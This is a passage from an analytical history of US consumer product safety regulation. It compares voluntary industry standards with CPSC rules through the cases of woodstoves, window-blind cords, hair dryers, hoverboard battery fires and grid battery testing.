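CPSC economists put the cost at $2.80 a stove, or $3.6 million a year, and calculated that the rule would pay for itself if it reduced fires by 7 per cent. A member of the agency's staff told Cheit that information campaigns could be expected to achieve a reduction of about 2 per cent at most. More than 70 per cent of new stoves already had equivalent labels, which would bring the overall reduction down to about 0.6 per cent. The extra cost would also be lower, since most manufacturers were already printing labels, but a 2 per cent reduction among the newly labelled stoves would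 still be well below the 7 per cent needed to justify the cost of labelling them.

The CPSC went ahead with its rule mainly because it considered compliance with UL's standard, UL 1482, too low, although by then a statute required it to defer to adequate voluntary standards. A market survey had found that laboratories certified about 80 per cent of new stoves to UL 1482. Compliance with the CPSC's rule turned out to be about 70 per cent at best and possibly well below 50 per cent.

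The two figures do not measure quite the same thing. The 80 per cent counts certified stoves, and some of UL's competitors were lax about the labelling requirements, while the CPSC's figures depend on how strictly one reads a vague rule. Still, Cheit explains the gap convincingly. A laboratory had a contract with each manufacturer and, in UL's case, inspected the factory regularly. The CPSC had trouble even reaching the small family firms that made many of the stoves. Its rule required a "legible" warning but set no minimum letter size, and a few firms stamped the warning into aluminium plates, where it was very hard to read. The agency eventually asked the laboratories to make manufacturers write better instructions.

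The CPSC may have done more good before its rule took effect than after. UL changed its labels to match the proposed rule almost entirely, and the share of new stoves that were certified rose from about 10 per cent in 1978 to about 80 per cent in late 1980. Building codes and liability insurers were also pushing manufacturers towards certification, so the CPSC deserves only part of the credit.

Like UL, the CPSC left householders to deal with creosote. In a 1982 CPSC warning, its chairman listed creosote among the causes of stove fires but put more emphasis on faulty installation. The agency's *Chimneys* advised people to inspect their chimneys often and avoid long, slow fires. Cheit thinks the agency misjudged how important creosote was and also wanted to avoid a technical standard that it might have to defend in court. Judges had already rejected its warning signs for swimming-pool slides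 for lack of evidence that the signs would work.

### Private and government standards in four cases

Woodstoves were one of four cases in which Cheit compared a private standard with a government rule on the same hazard. He judged each standard and rule by whether its benefits were real and roughly in proportion to its costs. In the table, "too strict" means that a requirement's costs exceeded its likely benefits, so the term can apply even to a modest label.

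| Hazard | Private standard | Government rule |
|---|---|---|
| Woodstove fires | UL: reasonable | CPSC: too strict |
| Unvented gas heaters | American Gas Association laboratory and ANSI committee: reasonable | CPSC: reasonable |
| Fires in aircraft cabins | NFPA: too strict | Federal Aviation Administration: too strict |
| Grain elevator explosions | NFPA: too lax | OSHA: reasonable |

These are one scholar's judgements on four cases, and he chose unusual cases in which both sectors had acted. They are enough to refute the idea that private standards are always weak. NFPA's engineers more than doubled the number of fire extinguishers their aircraft standard required, relying on rules of thumb and without discussing the cost. But NFPA's grain elevator standard barely addressed the dust that fuels explosions, and it applied only to new buildings.

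The gas heaters are the closest parallel to creosote. An unvented heater can kill people with carbon monoxide in a poorly ventilated room. A device that shuts the heater off when oxygen runs low had been available in Europe since 1961, but the American committee made it optional. Committee members saw poisoning as the result of misuse, and manufacturers feared lawsuits if the device failed. The CPSC made the device compulsory after the National Bureau of Standards tested it, and it soon became standard equipment. The CPSC never proposed a technical requirement for creosote, so UL faced no comparable pressure to add one.

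Cheit found that government was better placed to pay for research of this kind and to collect field-failure data. A laboratory that paid for either would also be helping its competitors, and manufacturers were reluctant to share accident reports that might be used against them in court. UL relied largely on newspaper cuttings and conversations with building inspectors. The CPSC collected reports from hospital emergency rooms, and its own investigators looked into about 150 woodstove incidents in 1980 and 1981.

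Even so, few of the investigators' reports recorded whether the stove was certified. Fire departments almost never noted the type of stove or its distance from the wall. No database separated certified stoves from uncertified ones, so neither UL nor the CPSC could tell whether stoves that met UL 1482 caused fewer fires.

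## When regulators had to wait for voluntary standards, 1981–2014

In 1981, while the CPSC was still working on its woodstove label, Congress limited the agency's power to write rules. Since then, the CPSC has had to rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own if following the voluntary standard would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk of injury and the industry is likely to comply substantially.

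Congress created the CPSC through the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 because people doubted private standards. *Governing Safety*, a history of the federal commission that preceded the CPSC, describes 22 days of hearings between 1968 and 1970. UL and several trade associations defended self-regulation at the hearings, but the commissioners and many witnesses questioned whether private measures could prevent enough injuries. In 1981, Congress required the CPSC to defer to private standards for any hazard they could adequately address.

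On paper, this duty to defer is narrow. It doesn't apply to a standard that leaves the hazard in place or one that many makers ignore. No fixed percentage defines substantial compliance. In its *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2011), the CPSC says it judges compliance case by case, and it cites legislative history that favours counting complying products rather than complying makers.

### How waiting became the default

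The CPSC has no power to approve products before they go on sale, so it usually learns of a hazard late, from injuries. The death certificates in its records can be two or more years old, according to GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2012).

CPSC staff then take their injury data to the committee that writes the relevant standard. The law sets no deadline for the committee to finish, according to GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2014). Under the CPSC's own regulation, staff could present research and even draft text, but they could not vote. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (May 2012), an earlier report with the same title, found this stricter than the government's general guidance, which allowed agencies to vote. The CPSC wanted to avoid seeming to endorse a particular standard. It also had only about 25 staff following 68 standards in 2012.

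The CPSC's *16 C.F.R. Subpart A—General Policies* lets the agency put off its own rule if the committee's standard is adequate in all but a few areas. The agency can then ask the committee to fix those areas, and it waits again while the committee works on them.

If the CPSC decides to stop waiting, it must make several findings before it can issue a rule:

- The rule is in the public interest and reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk.
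- Any existing voluntary standard is inadequate, or makers are unlikely to comply with it substantially.
- The expected benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs.
- The rule is the least burdensome way to reduce the risk adequately.

The CPSC must also publish an analysis of the costs, benefits and alternatives, and respond to significant comments. Agency officials told GAO that studying the alternatives took a lot of time, and a legal expert told it that a rule on cigarette lighters had taken ten years. The CPSC still hadn't finished a rule on fires in upholstered furniture when GAO reported in 2014. GAO's May 2012 report dated the start of work on that rule to 1972, but its 2014 report dated it to 1994. The duty to defer to voluntary standards can't explain all of that delay, because the CPSC also had to consider that some of the flame retardants manufacturers might use may cause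 cancer.

While the CPSC waits for a voluntary standard, it can act against individual products, but this is slow if a maker resists. In 2009 it began learning that small children were swallowing high-powered magnets. After talks with one maker failed, it filed a complaint in July 2012, only its second in 11 years for any product, and settled the case in May 2014. The CPSC can also ask a court to declare a product an imminent hazard. Officials told GAO in 2014 that they had tried this once, against lawn darts in 1986, and failed. But GAO's May 2012 report describes another such lawsuit from the 1980s, over all-terrain vehicles, which ended in a settlement.

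The law never prevented the CPSC from acting when a voluntary standard was inadequate. But going back to a standards committee took the agency little effort, while writing a rule took years of analysis and could lead to a lawsuit. The CPSC's staff had also shrunk, from 890 in 1975 to 528 in 2014.

Industry representatives defended the arrangement, telling GAO that committees worked faster than federal rulemaking and that companies complied more readily with standards they had helped to write. The woodstove case supports the second claim, since more makers followed UL 1482 than the CPSC's label rule. Some people GAO interviewed put compliance as high as 90 per cent for certain standards, but nobody was checking that figure. The CPSC had run no formal programme to test products against voluntary standards since 2002, and its compliance databases had no field showing whether a voluntary standard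 covered a product.

### Window cords, 1994–2023

A child can strangle on the cord of a window blind by putting their head through a loop or winding a loose cord around their neck. Pressure on the blood vessels can cause unconsciousness within 15 seconds and death in two to three minutes, according to the CPSC's *Safety Standard for Operating Cords on Custom Window Coverings* (2022). Strangulation is usually silent, so a parent nearby may not notice.

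The CPSC received reports of these deaths in the early 1990s and began working with the industry in 1994, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Challenge of Keeping Hazardous Consumer Products Off the Market*. The first voluntary standard, written by the Window Covering Manufacturers Association (WCMA), a trade association, followed in 1996. It set requirements for cord length and warnings and eliminated cords that ended in loops, but children could still strangle on the long cords it allowed. By 2014 the WCMA had revised the standard at least six times, and some consumer groups argued that none of the revisions was designed to eliminate the risk.

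Both sides knew what caused the deaths but disagreed about the cost of preventing them. Some manufacturers accepted that cordless blinds would remove the hazard, but said that requiring them would cost some firms too much and make blinds unaffordable for some customers. The standard continued to allow cords and relied partly on warnings. CPSC staff later observed that most of the window coverings involved in strangulations carried the permanent warning label that the standard required. In a study for the CPSC, caregivers did not realise how quickly strangulation happens and could not recognise the purpose of the safety devices that came with the blinds.

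Consumer groups also objected to how the committee worked. Its members kept consumer representatives out of a technical subcommittee until the CPSC appealed to the industry to let them in. A coalition of consumer groups withdrew from the process in 2011 and petitioned the CPSC for a mandatory rule in May 2013. In September 2014, twenty years after the work began, no finished standard resolved the hazard. Nearly 200 children had died over those two decades, according to The Regulatory Review. The CPSC granted the petition on 8 October 2014, six days before GAO released its report.

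In January 2018 the WCMA published a much stronger standard, which took effect that December. It required stock blinds, meaning those substantially made before sale, to have either no operating cord, an inaccessible cord or a cord no longer than 8 inches. It exempted custom-made products, which accounted for about 44 per cent of units sold. The CPSC says sales of stock products then rose even though some prices doubled, which weakens the argument that customers could not afford safer blinds. Cordless mechanisms may still not suit some very large or heavy custom products.

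The CPSC proposed extending the same requirements to custom blinds in January 2022. It estimated the cost at as little as $24 per household about every ten years, or 5 per cent of the price of replacing all of a home's custom window coverings. The WCMA proposed its own revision that month. CPSC staff judged that the revision would still allow cords and loops long enough to go around a child's neck, and they voted against it. GAO had recommended in 2012 that the agency consider a more active role in committees, and the CPSC's *New Actions to Determine the Feasibility of More Active Participation* had listed voting as one option. The CPSC and three consumer organisations also objected to the revision, which led to a second ballot, but ANSI still published it in December 2022.

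The CPSC had issued its own rule on 28 November. The WCMA filed a lawsuit two days later, according to WCMA's *U.S. Court of Appeals Vacates Consumer Product Safety Commission Rule*. The court suspended the rule on 10 January 2023, a date given in Public Citizen's *Window Covering Manufacturers Ass'n v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, and struck it down that September. Writing for a unanimous court, Pan (2023), in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, found three faults:

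- The CPSC had not published the incident reports behind its estimate of the rule's benefits.
- It had wrongly relied on certain data in its analysis of costs and benefits.
- It had arbitrarily given makers only 180 days to comply, against the advice of its own staff.

The court vacated the rule over process, not because of the duty to defer. Product Safety Letter's *Court Vacates CPSC Rule on Custom Window Coverings over Process* (2023) reports that the court accepted the CPSC's analysis of the 2018 standard and that the agency could write a new rule to address the court's concerns. But 29 years after the work began, custom blinds were again subject only to the industry's standard, whose 2022 revision was not due to take effect until June 2024.

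The CPSC's figures do not yet show whether the 2018 standard saved lives. They record 82 deaths from 2009 to 2018, or 8.2 a year, and 18 from 2019 to 2021, or six a year. But reports for the later years were still arriving, and many old blinds were still in use because most types last seven years or more. In 31 of the 33 fatal and nonfatal incidents between 2019 and 2021, staff could not establish whether the product was stock or custom. The WCMA says that incidents have steadily declined under the voluntary standard. The CPSC's count fell from 48 in 2009 to 10 in 2011, but then fluctuated between 8 and 17 a year without a steady decline.

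### Hair dryers, 1980–2011

A hair dryer that falls into a bath can electrocute the person in it. The heating element is usually bare wire, and water gives the current a new path. The CPSC and UL warned in a joint notice that a dryer is still dangerous when switched off if it is plugged in. UL had changed the warnings it required on dryers after the CPSC passed on reports of deaths and injuries.

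In 1985 UL revised its standard, UL 859, to require protection in the dryer itself, not just warnings. The usual solution is a circuit interrupter in a large, block-shaped plug. If the dryer gets wet and current leaks out of its normal circuit, the interrupter cuts the power in a fraction of a second.

The first version of the requirement took effect in October 1987 and covered only dryers that were switched off. A dryer could comply and still kill someone who dropped it in the bath while using it. A second revision, effective 1 January 1991, extended the protection to dryers that were running. It is unclear when this revision was drafted, because the CPSC dates it to 1987 but also says that it followed the 1990 edition of the National Electrical Code.

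The CPSC's 2011 document gives the number of reported electrocutions from dryers in contact with water:

| Period | Protection UL required | Reported deaths | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1986 | None | 110 | 15.7 |
| 1987–1990 | When switched off, from October 1987 | 39 | 9.8 |
| 1991–1997 | Whether on or off | 12 | 1.7 |
| 1998–2007 | Whether on or off, with most older dryers gone | 3 | 0.3 |

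Deaths per year fell by 98 per cent between the first period and the last. This is much better evidence than exists for woodstoves or UL's early labels, because the deaths have a specific cause and fell further each time the protection improved or old dryers went out of use.

This still doesn't prove that the standard caused the whole decline. The figures are reported deaths, not deaths per dryer in use. Few dryers in homes in 1987 could have had the new protection, so some of the early decline may have had another cause. Interrupters in bathroom outlets would also have protected people using old dryers. But it is hard to see what other than the standard would have nearly eliminated this one kind of death within about a decade.

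### Turning a voluntary requirement into grounds for recall

Some makers kept selling dryers without the protection. In November 2002 the CPSC's director of compliance told manufacturers and importers in a letter that staff considered these dryers defective, including "professional" models that consumers could buy. The agency later sent a similar letter about hoverboards. There were 30 recalls of unprotected dryers between 1991 and the drafting of a formal rule in 2010.

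Congress gave the CPSC a quicker method in 2008. The agency can now issue a rule listing the presence or absence of a feature as a "substantial product hazard". To do so, it must find that inspectors can readily observe the feature, that a voluntary standard covers it, that the standard has reduced injuries and that products substantially comply with the standard. After that, the CPSC does not have to prove the hazard again for each product. It can order a company to offer a repair, replacement or refund, and the government must refuse the product at the border, as the CPSC's *Hand Supported Hair Dryers* explains.

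Unprotected hair dryers were the first entry on the list. An inspector could recognize a protected dryer by its block-shaped plug, and the CPSC estimated that more than 95 per cent of dryers on sale already complied. It proposed the rule in May 2010 and issued the final version in June 2011. Two legal experts told GAO that this power in effect made a voluntary standard mandatory without the usual rulemaking.

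However, the CPSC can use the list only after a voluntary standard has worked. By the time it listed hair dryers, UL's first requirement had been in force for nearly 24 years and deaths had fallen to about one every three years. Listing helps against the few makers and importers who don't follow the standard, but it can't make a committee write a better one. It is also of little use for hazards an inspector can't see, such as lead in paint.

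The same limit applied to window cords. Alongside its rule on custom blinds, the CPSC issued its *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2022), which covered the cord hazards that the 2018 standard had adequately addressed, including operating cords on stock blinds. The CPSC could not list operating cords on custom blinds because the standard still permitted hazardous ones. Regulating those cords required the full rule, which a court struck down.

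### Why hair dryers moved faster than blinds

Nobody disputed that cords strangled children, but a clear cause was not enough to bring a quick response. The two products differed in several other ways, and with so few cases any explanation is an inference.

The cost and inconvenience of the solution probably mattered. An interrupter in the plug left the dryer working as before, whereas removing cords meant redesigning many blinds. The CPSC does not give a price for the interrupter, so the difference in cost is a reasonable guess. The structure of the industry may have mattered too. Three suppliers accounted for about 92 per cent of hair-dryer sales in 2007, while the three largest makers of window coverings had almost 38 per cent of their market in 2020 and shared it with more than 1,800 small manufacturers and retailers.

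The standards also had different authors. UL wrote the hair-dryer standard and could withhold its mark from makers that did not comply. Starting in 1990, the electrical code also required protection. The window-covering standard came from the manufacturers' own trade association, whose members would have to pay for any stricter requirement.

The threat of federal regulation seems to have prompted makers of window blinds to act. Their 2018 standard followed the CPSC's first formal step towards a rule in January 2015, and their 2022 revision came as the agency was proposing one. The timing could be a coincidence, but infant products offer a better comparison. In 2008 Congress ordered the CPSC to make standards for cribs, strollers and similar products mandatory, using a faster procedure without the usual cost-benefit requirements. Consumer representatives told GAO that standards committees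 had ignored or voted down the CPSC's suggestions before this change and adopted many more of them afterwards. These representatives were not neutral, but they were comparing the same agency's influence before and after the threat became credible. The CPSC's account of hair dryers mentions no comparable threat before UL acted, so a threat may not be necessary when makers can easily accept the solution.

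One commissioner suggested to GAO that the CPSC should be able to set a deadline and write a rule itself if the industry had not produced a standard by then. Agency officials replied that some hazards were too complex for a meaningful deadline. That objection is weak for window cords, because cordless products were already on sale. A deadline would have forced an earlier decision, but the CPSC would still have had to publish its injury data and give makers a defensible amount of time to comply.

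## Hoverboard fires and a standard written in months, 2015–2018

Hoverboards, which are self-balancing two-wheeled electric scooters that people ride standing up, run on rechargeable lithium-ion batteries, and in late 2015 they began catching fire. UL published requirements for them within about two months, and three weeks later the CPSC began enforcing those requirements instead of writing its own rule. With window blinds, the CPSC had spent years waiting for an adequate standard.

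### From the first fires to a consensus standard

The CPSC's count of hoverboard fires starts on 1 December 2015, and the intervals below are measured from that date. By 17 February 2016, consumers in 24 states had reported 52 fires, which caused more than $2 million in damage and destroyed two homes, according to Howell (2016), the agency's acting head of compliance.

| Date | Event | Days since 1 December 2015 |
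|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2015 | Amazon stops all hoverboard sales | 10 |
| 29 January 2016 (probable) | UL publishes an outline of investigation, UL 2272 | 59 |
| 2 February 2016 | UL starts accepting boards for certification | 63 |
| 18 February 2016 | CPSC staff call boards that don't meet UL 2272 defective | 79 |
| March 2016 | UL discusses the draft with makers, suppliers and regulators | 91–121 |
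| 10 May 2016 | UL certifies the first board | 161 |
| 6 July 2016 | Ten firms recall about 501,000 boards | 218 |
| 21 November 2016 | UL publishes the consensus edition | 356 |
| 22 February 2018 | CPSC staff renew their letter, citing the consensus edition | 814 |

The true starting point was somewhat earlier. News of hoverboard fires had already led Amazon to open an investigation in November, according to the federal appeals court opinion in *Fox, et al. v. Amazon.com, Inc* (Clay, 2019). Counting from then would lengthen every interval by up to a month.

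UL most likely published the outline on 29 January 2016. UL (2017) gives only the month, but CPSC's *Hoverboard Safety Alert* told owners that a board bought before that day could not comply with UL 2272.

UL announced on 2 February 2016 that makers could submit hoverboards for certification (UL, 2016). It announced the first certificate, for a model from the Chinese company Ninebot, 14 weeks later (UL, 2016). A UL manager had estimated that certification would take four to eight weeks if nothing unexpected came up.

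The consensus edition followed in November, less than a year after the count of fires began. By comparison, UL's woodstove ballot alone had taken more than 20 months. The committee included makers, retailers, battery-cell suppliers, laboratories, officials and users, and it widened the scope to similar devices with handles, including ones that don't balance themselves. The edition became a national standard in both the United States and Canada (UL, *Certification for Next Generation Personal e-Mobility*, 2016).

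UL then proposed giving makers 24 months to meet the new and revised requirements. Lee (2016), an engineer at the CPSC, replied that this was too long because boards that already met the outline should need only incremental changes. He asked for a deadline of 31 July 2017 instead. The disagreement was only about the revisions, and boards could be certified to the outline in the meantime.

### How UL wrote the outline

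UL's engineers started by buying about six hoverboards from different sellers and taking them apart, according to Teschler, a trade journalist who interviewed UL manager Ibrahim Jilani. Many of the boards carried UL marks that UL considered counterfeit. The boxes typically did not name a manufacturer, so nobody could trace a board to its factory. Jilani had seen the same signs of a grey market in Christmas tree lights, but those store much less energy.

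The engineers took most of the construction rules from UL 2271, an existing standard for the batteries of light electric vehicles. Because the result was only an outline, certification did not have to wait for a ballot. Rival laboratories could use the outline too, as Intertek's *The Balancing Act of Hoverboard Safety* (2016) told potential customers.

UL consulted the industry after publishing the outline. Robert Bigler, who made a one-wheeled board in California, went to the March meeting afraid that UL would make such products almost impossible to sell. He came away satisfied, telling Teschler that "the standard got edited as we spoke". Bigler also expected his own boards to pass easily and cheaper imports to struggle, so he had a commercial reason to like the draft. Because the consultation followed publication, makers could argue for changes but could not delay the first version.

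UL also didn't wait for a full explanation of the fires before publishing its outline. About nine days earlier, on 20 January, the CPSC's chairman had said that investigators were still looking for the root cause and were examining the battery packs and how they interacted with the circuit boards (Kaye, *Statement from U.S. CPSC Chairman Elliot F. Kaye*, 2016). The agency's laboratory tests produced melting and overheating but no fire, according to *All Hoverboards in U.S. 'Defective,' Says Gov't Agency* (Tom's Guide, 2016).

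It could do this because engineers already knew how lithium-ion batteries burn. A film 20 to 25 thousandths of a millimetre thick separates the two electrodes in a cell. A few specks of metal dust left in the cell at the factory can cause a short circuit across the film, and the current heats the cell. Cells with cobalt cathodes, which are common in hoverboards, become unstable at around 150°C and can go into thermal runaway, a self-heating reaction that ends in flaming gas or an explosion. The heat can then set off the next cell. A laboratory can test whether a board prevents the known triggers of this reaction without knowing which one caused a particular house fire.

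### Why UL tests the whole board

In December 2015 Amazon asked sellers to prove that their hoverboards met safety standards. Snyder (2015), in *Amazon Is Cracking Down on Unsafe Hoverboards*, quotes the request, which named UN 38.3, a set of tests for shipping lithium batteries, and UL 1642, a standard for the batteries themselves. Because both cover only batteries, a seller with genuine certificates for both could still have sold a dangerous board.

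Parts that are safe separately may not be safe together. Suppose a battery pack depends on its charger to stop at a certain voltage, and a factory pairs it with a charger built for a different pack. Each could have passed its own test, but the charger could overcharge the cells. Component certificates also misled buyers, who might see a genuine mark for a power supply and think it covered the hoverboard.

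UL 2272 therefore applies most of its tests to a complete board. UL described the main ones in a 2016 paper on the outline:

- In the overcharge, over-discharge and short-circuit tests, the laboratory introduces a single fault into the protection circuit. The battery must not catch fire, explode or rupture even though one safeguard has failed.
- An imbalance test checks what happens when one cell in a series holds a different charge from the others. The board has to keep every cell within its limits.
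- A temperature test runs the board at its maximum rates of charging and discharging to see whether the cells or other critical parts get too hot.
- The mechanical tests include vibration, shock, crushing by an overweight load and three drops onto concrete from a height of about one metre.
- The environmental tests include splashing, partial immersion to imitate a puddle, and rapid changes of temperature.
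- Motor tests overload the motor and stop it from turning, to check that it does not overheat.

After most of these tests, the laboratory charges and discharges the board again if it still works, since a drop can damage a battery without visible signs. An electrolyte leak or a risk of electric shock also counts as a failure, according to ULSE's *Standards Matter*. Other requirements cover the labels, the instructions and the flame resistance of the casing.

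UL's January 2017 paper on the consensus edition lists three tests that its earlier paper did not, covering leakage current, electrical grounding and whether a handle can bear four times the device's weight. As with woodstoves, most of the fire protection was therefore in the draft before anyone voted on it.

A phone can switch off when it detects too high a voltage in its battery, but a hoverboard that did so might throw its rider. Bigler thought makers would have to redesign their boards to slow down before switching off.

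### Airlines, Amazon and the CPSC

Delta, United and American announced hoverboard bans in the week of 7 December 2015, according to Suciu (2015) in *Bad Batteries May Cause Hoverboard Craze to Flame Out*. Amazon stopped sales that Friday, possibly just after the airlines acted. Delta complained that makers did not consistently state the size or power of their batteries, some of which exceeded the legal limit of 160 watt-hours (Fortune, 2016). More than 60 airlines eventually banned hoverboards, as did New York's transit authority and over 20 colleges. These bans protected aircraft, trains and dormitories, but people could still buy a board and charge it at home.

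Amazon could do more because it controlled a very large share of the supply. Its investigation had found at least 17 complaints of fires or explosions in the United States involving boards sold on its marketplace. Its product safety manager thought the whole category was bad and had removed his own hoverboard from his home by the time senior staff saw the findings on 10 December. Amazon stopped sales worldwide the next day.

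By then customers had bought about 250,000 boards through Amazon in the previous 30 days. About a quarter of these were still on their way. Some 187,000 had already arrived, and many of them were probably unopened Christmas presents. Amazon scheduled staff to work on 26 December to watch for reports of more fires. But its email to buyers, which it had designed to be "non-alarmist", mentioned only "safety issues" with products that contain lithium-ion batteries, and not fire, explosions or the halt in sales.

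One recipient was Megan Fox, who had bought a board for $274.79 in early November. On 9 January 2016 its battery started a fire that destroyed her family's house near Nashville, and two of her children escaped by jumping from upstairs windows. She testified that she would not have kept the board if she had known what Amazon knew. The appeals court revived part of the family's lawsuit in 2019. Amazon has said that 17 unverified complaints about thousands of products were too few to establish a trend, and that it was the first company to stop sales.

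Hoverboards were back on Amazon by 21 January, when Fortune found them among the popular products in several categories, but Amazon stopped selling them again in late February, according to Consumerist's *Hoverboards Vanish From Amazon… Again* (2016). In between, a cautious retailer had no good way to tell safe boards from dangerous ones. The certificates it could ask for covered only components, and none existed yet for a complete board.

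In a letter of 18 February, Howell told makers, importers and retailers that CPSC staff considered any board that did not meet UL 2272 defective. The agency might have such boards detained or seized at the border and might seek a recall of those already in the country. UL had not certified any boards yet, so the CPSC was in effect asking sellers to withdraw every hoverboard in the United States until one passed, which took another 82 days.

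Howell's letter had no legal force of its own. It set out the staff's view of what counted as a defect, which a company could have contested. The agency had used the same method against hair dryers 17 years after UL wrote the requirement. It acted against hoverboards after 20 days, relying on a text that no committee had voted on, from a company that sold the tests. Makers who disagreed with a requirement had little chance to say so before the agency endorsed it.

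Amazon did the most to cut sales in December, but the CPSC's letter probably mattered most overall. It applied to every seller, including those that had ignored the news reports, and it gave them all a standard to ask for, UL 2272. Amazon withdrew boards for the second time within days of the letter, and other retailers also removed theirs. Alibaba later agreed, at the CPSC's request, to require certificates for boards on two of its marketplaces. The letter would have been much weaker without UL 2272, because the agency would have had to show separately that each model was defective.

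Even so, compliance was not immediate. The boards in the July recall had been on sale until May 2016, three months after the letter.

UL and Bigler both expected more counterfeit marks once UL's certificate became valuable. UL put a holographic label on certified boards and helped customs officers identify fakes. According to Tom's Guide, UL had warned in January about false UL seals on the packaging of Swagway, one of the largest brands.

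### Fires, deaths and falls after the standard

On 6 July 2016, eight makers and importers and two retailers recalled about 501,000 hoverboards, counting all boards subject to the recall, whether or not owners returned them. CPSC's *Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Recalled by 10 Firms Due to Fire Hazard* (2016) cites at least 99 reports of batteries overheating, smoking, burning or exploding. More than half of the boards were Swagway's, and the company offered owners a repair or a credit towards a certified model, according to CPSC's *Swagway Recalls Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards* (2016). Consumer Federation of America's *CFA, KID, CU, PC, U.S. PIRG and NCHR Applaud CPSC's Hoverboard Recall* (2016) notes that CPSC had by then carried out more than 60 investigations.

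The fires did not stop. By 2 February 2018 the CPSC had reports of 283 fires or overheating incidents, which had destroyed six homes and injured 22 people, according to Kaye (2018). This was Robert Kaye, the agency's compliance director, not the former chairman. The pace of reports can be worked out from the agency's successive totals:

| Period | New reports | Reports per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2015 – 17 February 2016 | 52 | 20 |
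| 18 February – 6 July 2016 | 47 | 10 |
| 7 July 2016 – 2 February 2018 | 184 | 10 |

The rate halved after the first winter and then stayed the same for a year and a half. The standard can explain little of the initial drop, because UL did not certify any boards until May. The first period also included Christmas, when many people charged a new board for the first time. The first total counted only fires, while the later ones also included overheating, so fires alone may have fallen by more than half. Without an estimate of how many boards people were using, the figures cannot show whether the average board became safer.

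Robert Kaye offered better evidence when he wrote that the incidents "overwhelmingly" involved boards that did not comply with UL 2272. But that share too depends on which boards people owned. If 90 per cent of the hoverboards in use were old ones that did not comply, they would account for 90 per cent of the fires even if the standard made no difference. The CPSC warned owners that even a compliant board could overheat or catch fire.

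In March 2017, two girls, aged two and ten, died in a fire in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, that local fire officials blamed on a charging hoverboard. These were the first hoverboard fire deaths that the CPSC described in its letters. The hoverboard did not comply with UL 2272, which had by then existed for more than a year.

Hoverboard deaths later rose again. *Micromobility Products-Related Deaths, Injuries, and Hazard Patterns* (Tark, 2026) counts 17 from 2017 to 2024, including four in 2017, none in the next two years and eight in 2021. It attributes 11 of the 17 to five battery fires. That is hard to reconcile with the CPSC's own December 2022 announcement, which reported at least 11 hoverboard deaths in fire or overheating incidents since January 2021 alone. Including the two girls in Harrisburg brings the total to at least 13. The agency may have reclassified some cases. On either count,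 fires were still killing people five years after the outline appeared, and the totals do not show whether the boards were certified.

In February 2023, CPSC staff asked UL's committees to set up a working group on battery fires, citing the 2021–2022 deaths (Product Safety Letter, *Look at Micromobility Li-Ion Battery Fires, CPSC Urges UL*, 2023). By then the concern had spread to electric bicycles and scooters, and New York City later wrote UL 2272 into law for some of these devices.

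Falls injured far more people than fires did. Tark estimates that hoverboards led to 163,300 emergency department visits from 2017 to 2024, or about 20,000 a year. That figure covers all causes, but falls and collisions had caused most of the reported injuries from the start, and the CPSC knew of only 22 non-fatal fire injuries in its first 26 months of counting. UL 2272 does not cover falls, as UL told buyers.

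In January 2016 the CPSC's chairman hoped for standards covering both fires and falls. He suspected that some boards might lurch or speed up unexpectedly because their designs did not allow for riders of different weights, so that some falls would be due to design as well as inexperience. But fixing that would have required a new test of how boards respond to different riders, while UL could adapt its fire tests from existing ones. CBS News reported that hoverboard injuries fell by 26 per cent between 2021 and 2022, but an electrical standard is unlikely to be the reason.

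### What made the speed possible

Engineers understood the failure and, unlike with creosote, had existing tests they could use. The remedy was also already on the market, since the chairman expected hoverboards to use the same protections as ordinary laptops and phones. UL had much less to work from when it later covered AI products in UL 3115.

The harm was also easy to see and to attribute. When a board caught fire under a rider, there was little doubt about the cause, and one video of a hoverboard fire drew more than four million views in three months. The timing helped too, because retailers knew in December that thousands of boards were about to be unwrapped, and waiting for better data would have meant more fires.

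Finally, a few large companies controlled much of the route to the customer, although mall kiosks also sold hoverboards. The boards came from what Bigler described as thousands of factories, which were so hard to trace that regulators would have struggled to deal with them directly. Nobody ever identified the manufacturer of the board that burned down the Fox family's house. But Amazon could remove every board from its site in a day, and customs officers could stop a shipment without knowing who had made it.

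## Grid batteries and learning from explosions, 2017–2026

Power companies store electricity in lithium-ion batteries that can fail in the same way as a hoverboard's, but on a far larger scale. The maker packs cells into modules and stacks the modules in racks, and in many systems the racks fill a steel container. Thermal runaway in one cell can therefore spread through a whole rack. The failing cells also give off flammable gas, which feeds the fire if it burns as it escapes but can otherwise build up inside the container and explode.

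Engineers knew of the hazard before they had a test for it. *UL 9540A Large Scale Testing of Energy Storage Systems* (Barowy, 2019), a UL presentation, lists a lithium battery that went into thermal runaway in an American shopping mall in 2013. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that works with power companies, dates the incident to July. UL published a test method, UL 9540A, four years and four months later, in November 2017. A fire code for these systems, NFPA 855, followed in late 2019. *Large-Scale Fire Testing of Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2026), a fact sheet from the American Clean Power Association (ACP), a trade group, gives both publication dates. NFPA 855 is binding only where a state or city adopts it.

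### What UL 9540A measures

In the first five editions, the laboratory started with a single cell and worked up to a complete installation.

| Level | What the laboratory does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cell | Forces one cell into thermal runaway | How the cell burns, and what gas it gives off and how flammable that gas is |
| Module | Forces cells into runaway until neighbouring cells follow | How many cells it takes, and how much heat and gas the module releases |
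| Unit | Repeats this in a complete unit, typically a rack | Whether the fire spreads between modules, and the danger of explosion |
| Installation | Tests the unit together with the planned fire protection | Whether the protection works |

According to PVEL, a laboratory that advises project developers, testing stops at the first level if the cell won't go into thermal runaway or its gas isn't flammable.

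PVEL also says UL 9540A is not a pass/fail test. Codes limit how and where a developer may install batteries, and UL Solutions' *UL 9540A Test Method for Battery Energy Storage Systems (BESS)* explains that the method is for designs and sites that exceed those limits. A fire official has to decide whether such an installation is safe, which depends on the site as well as the battery.

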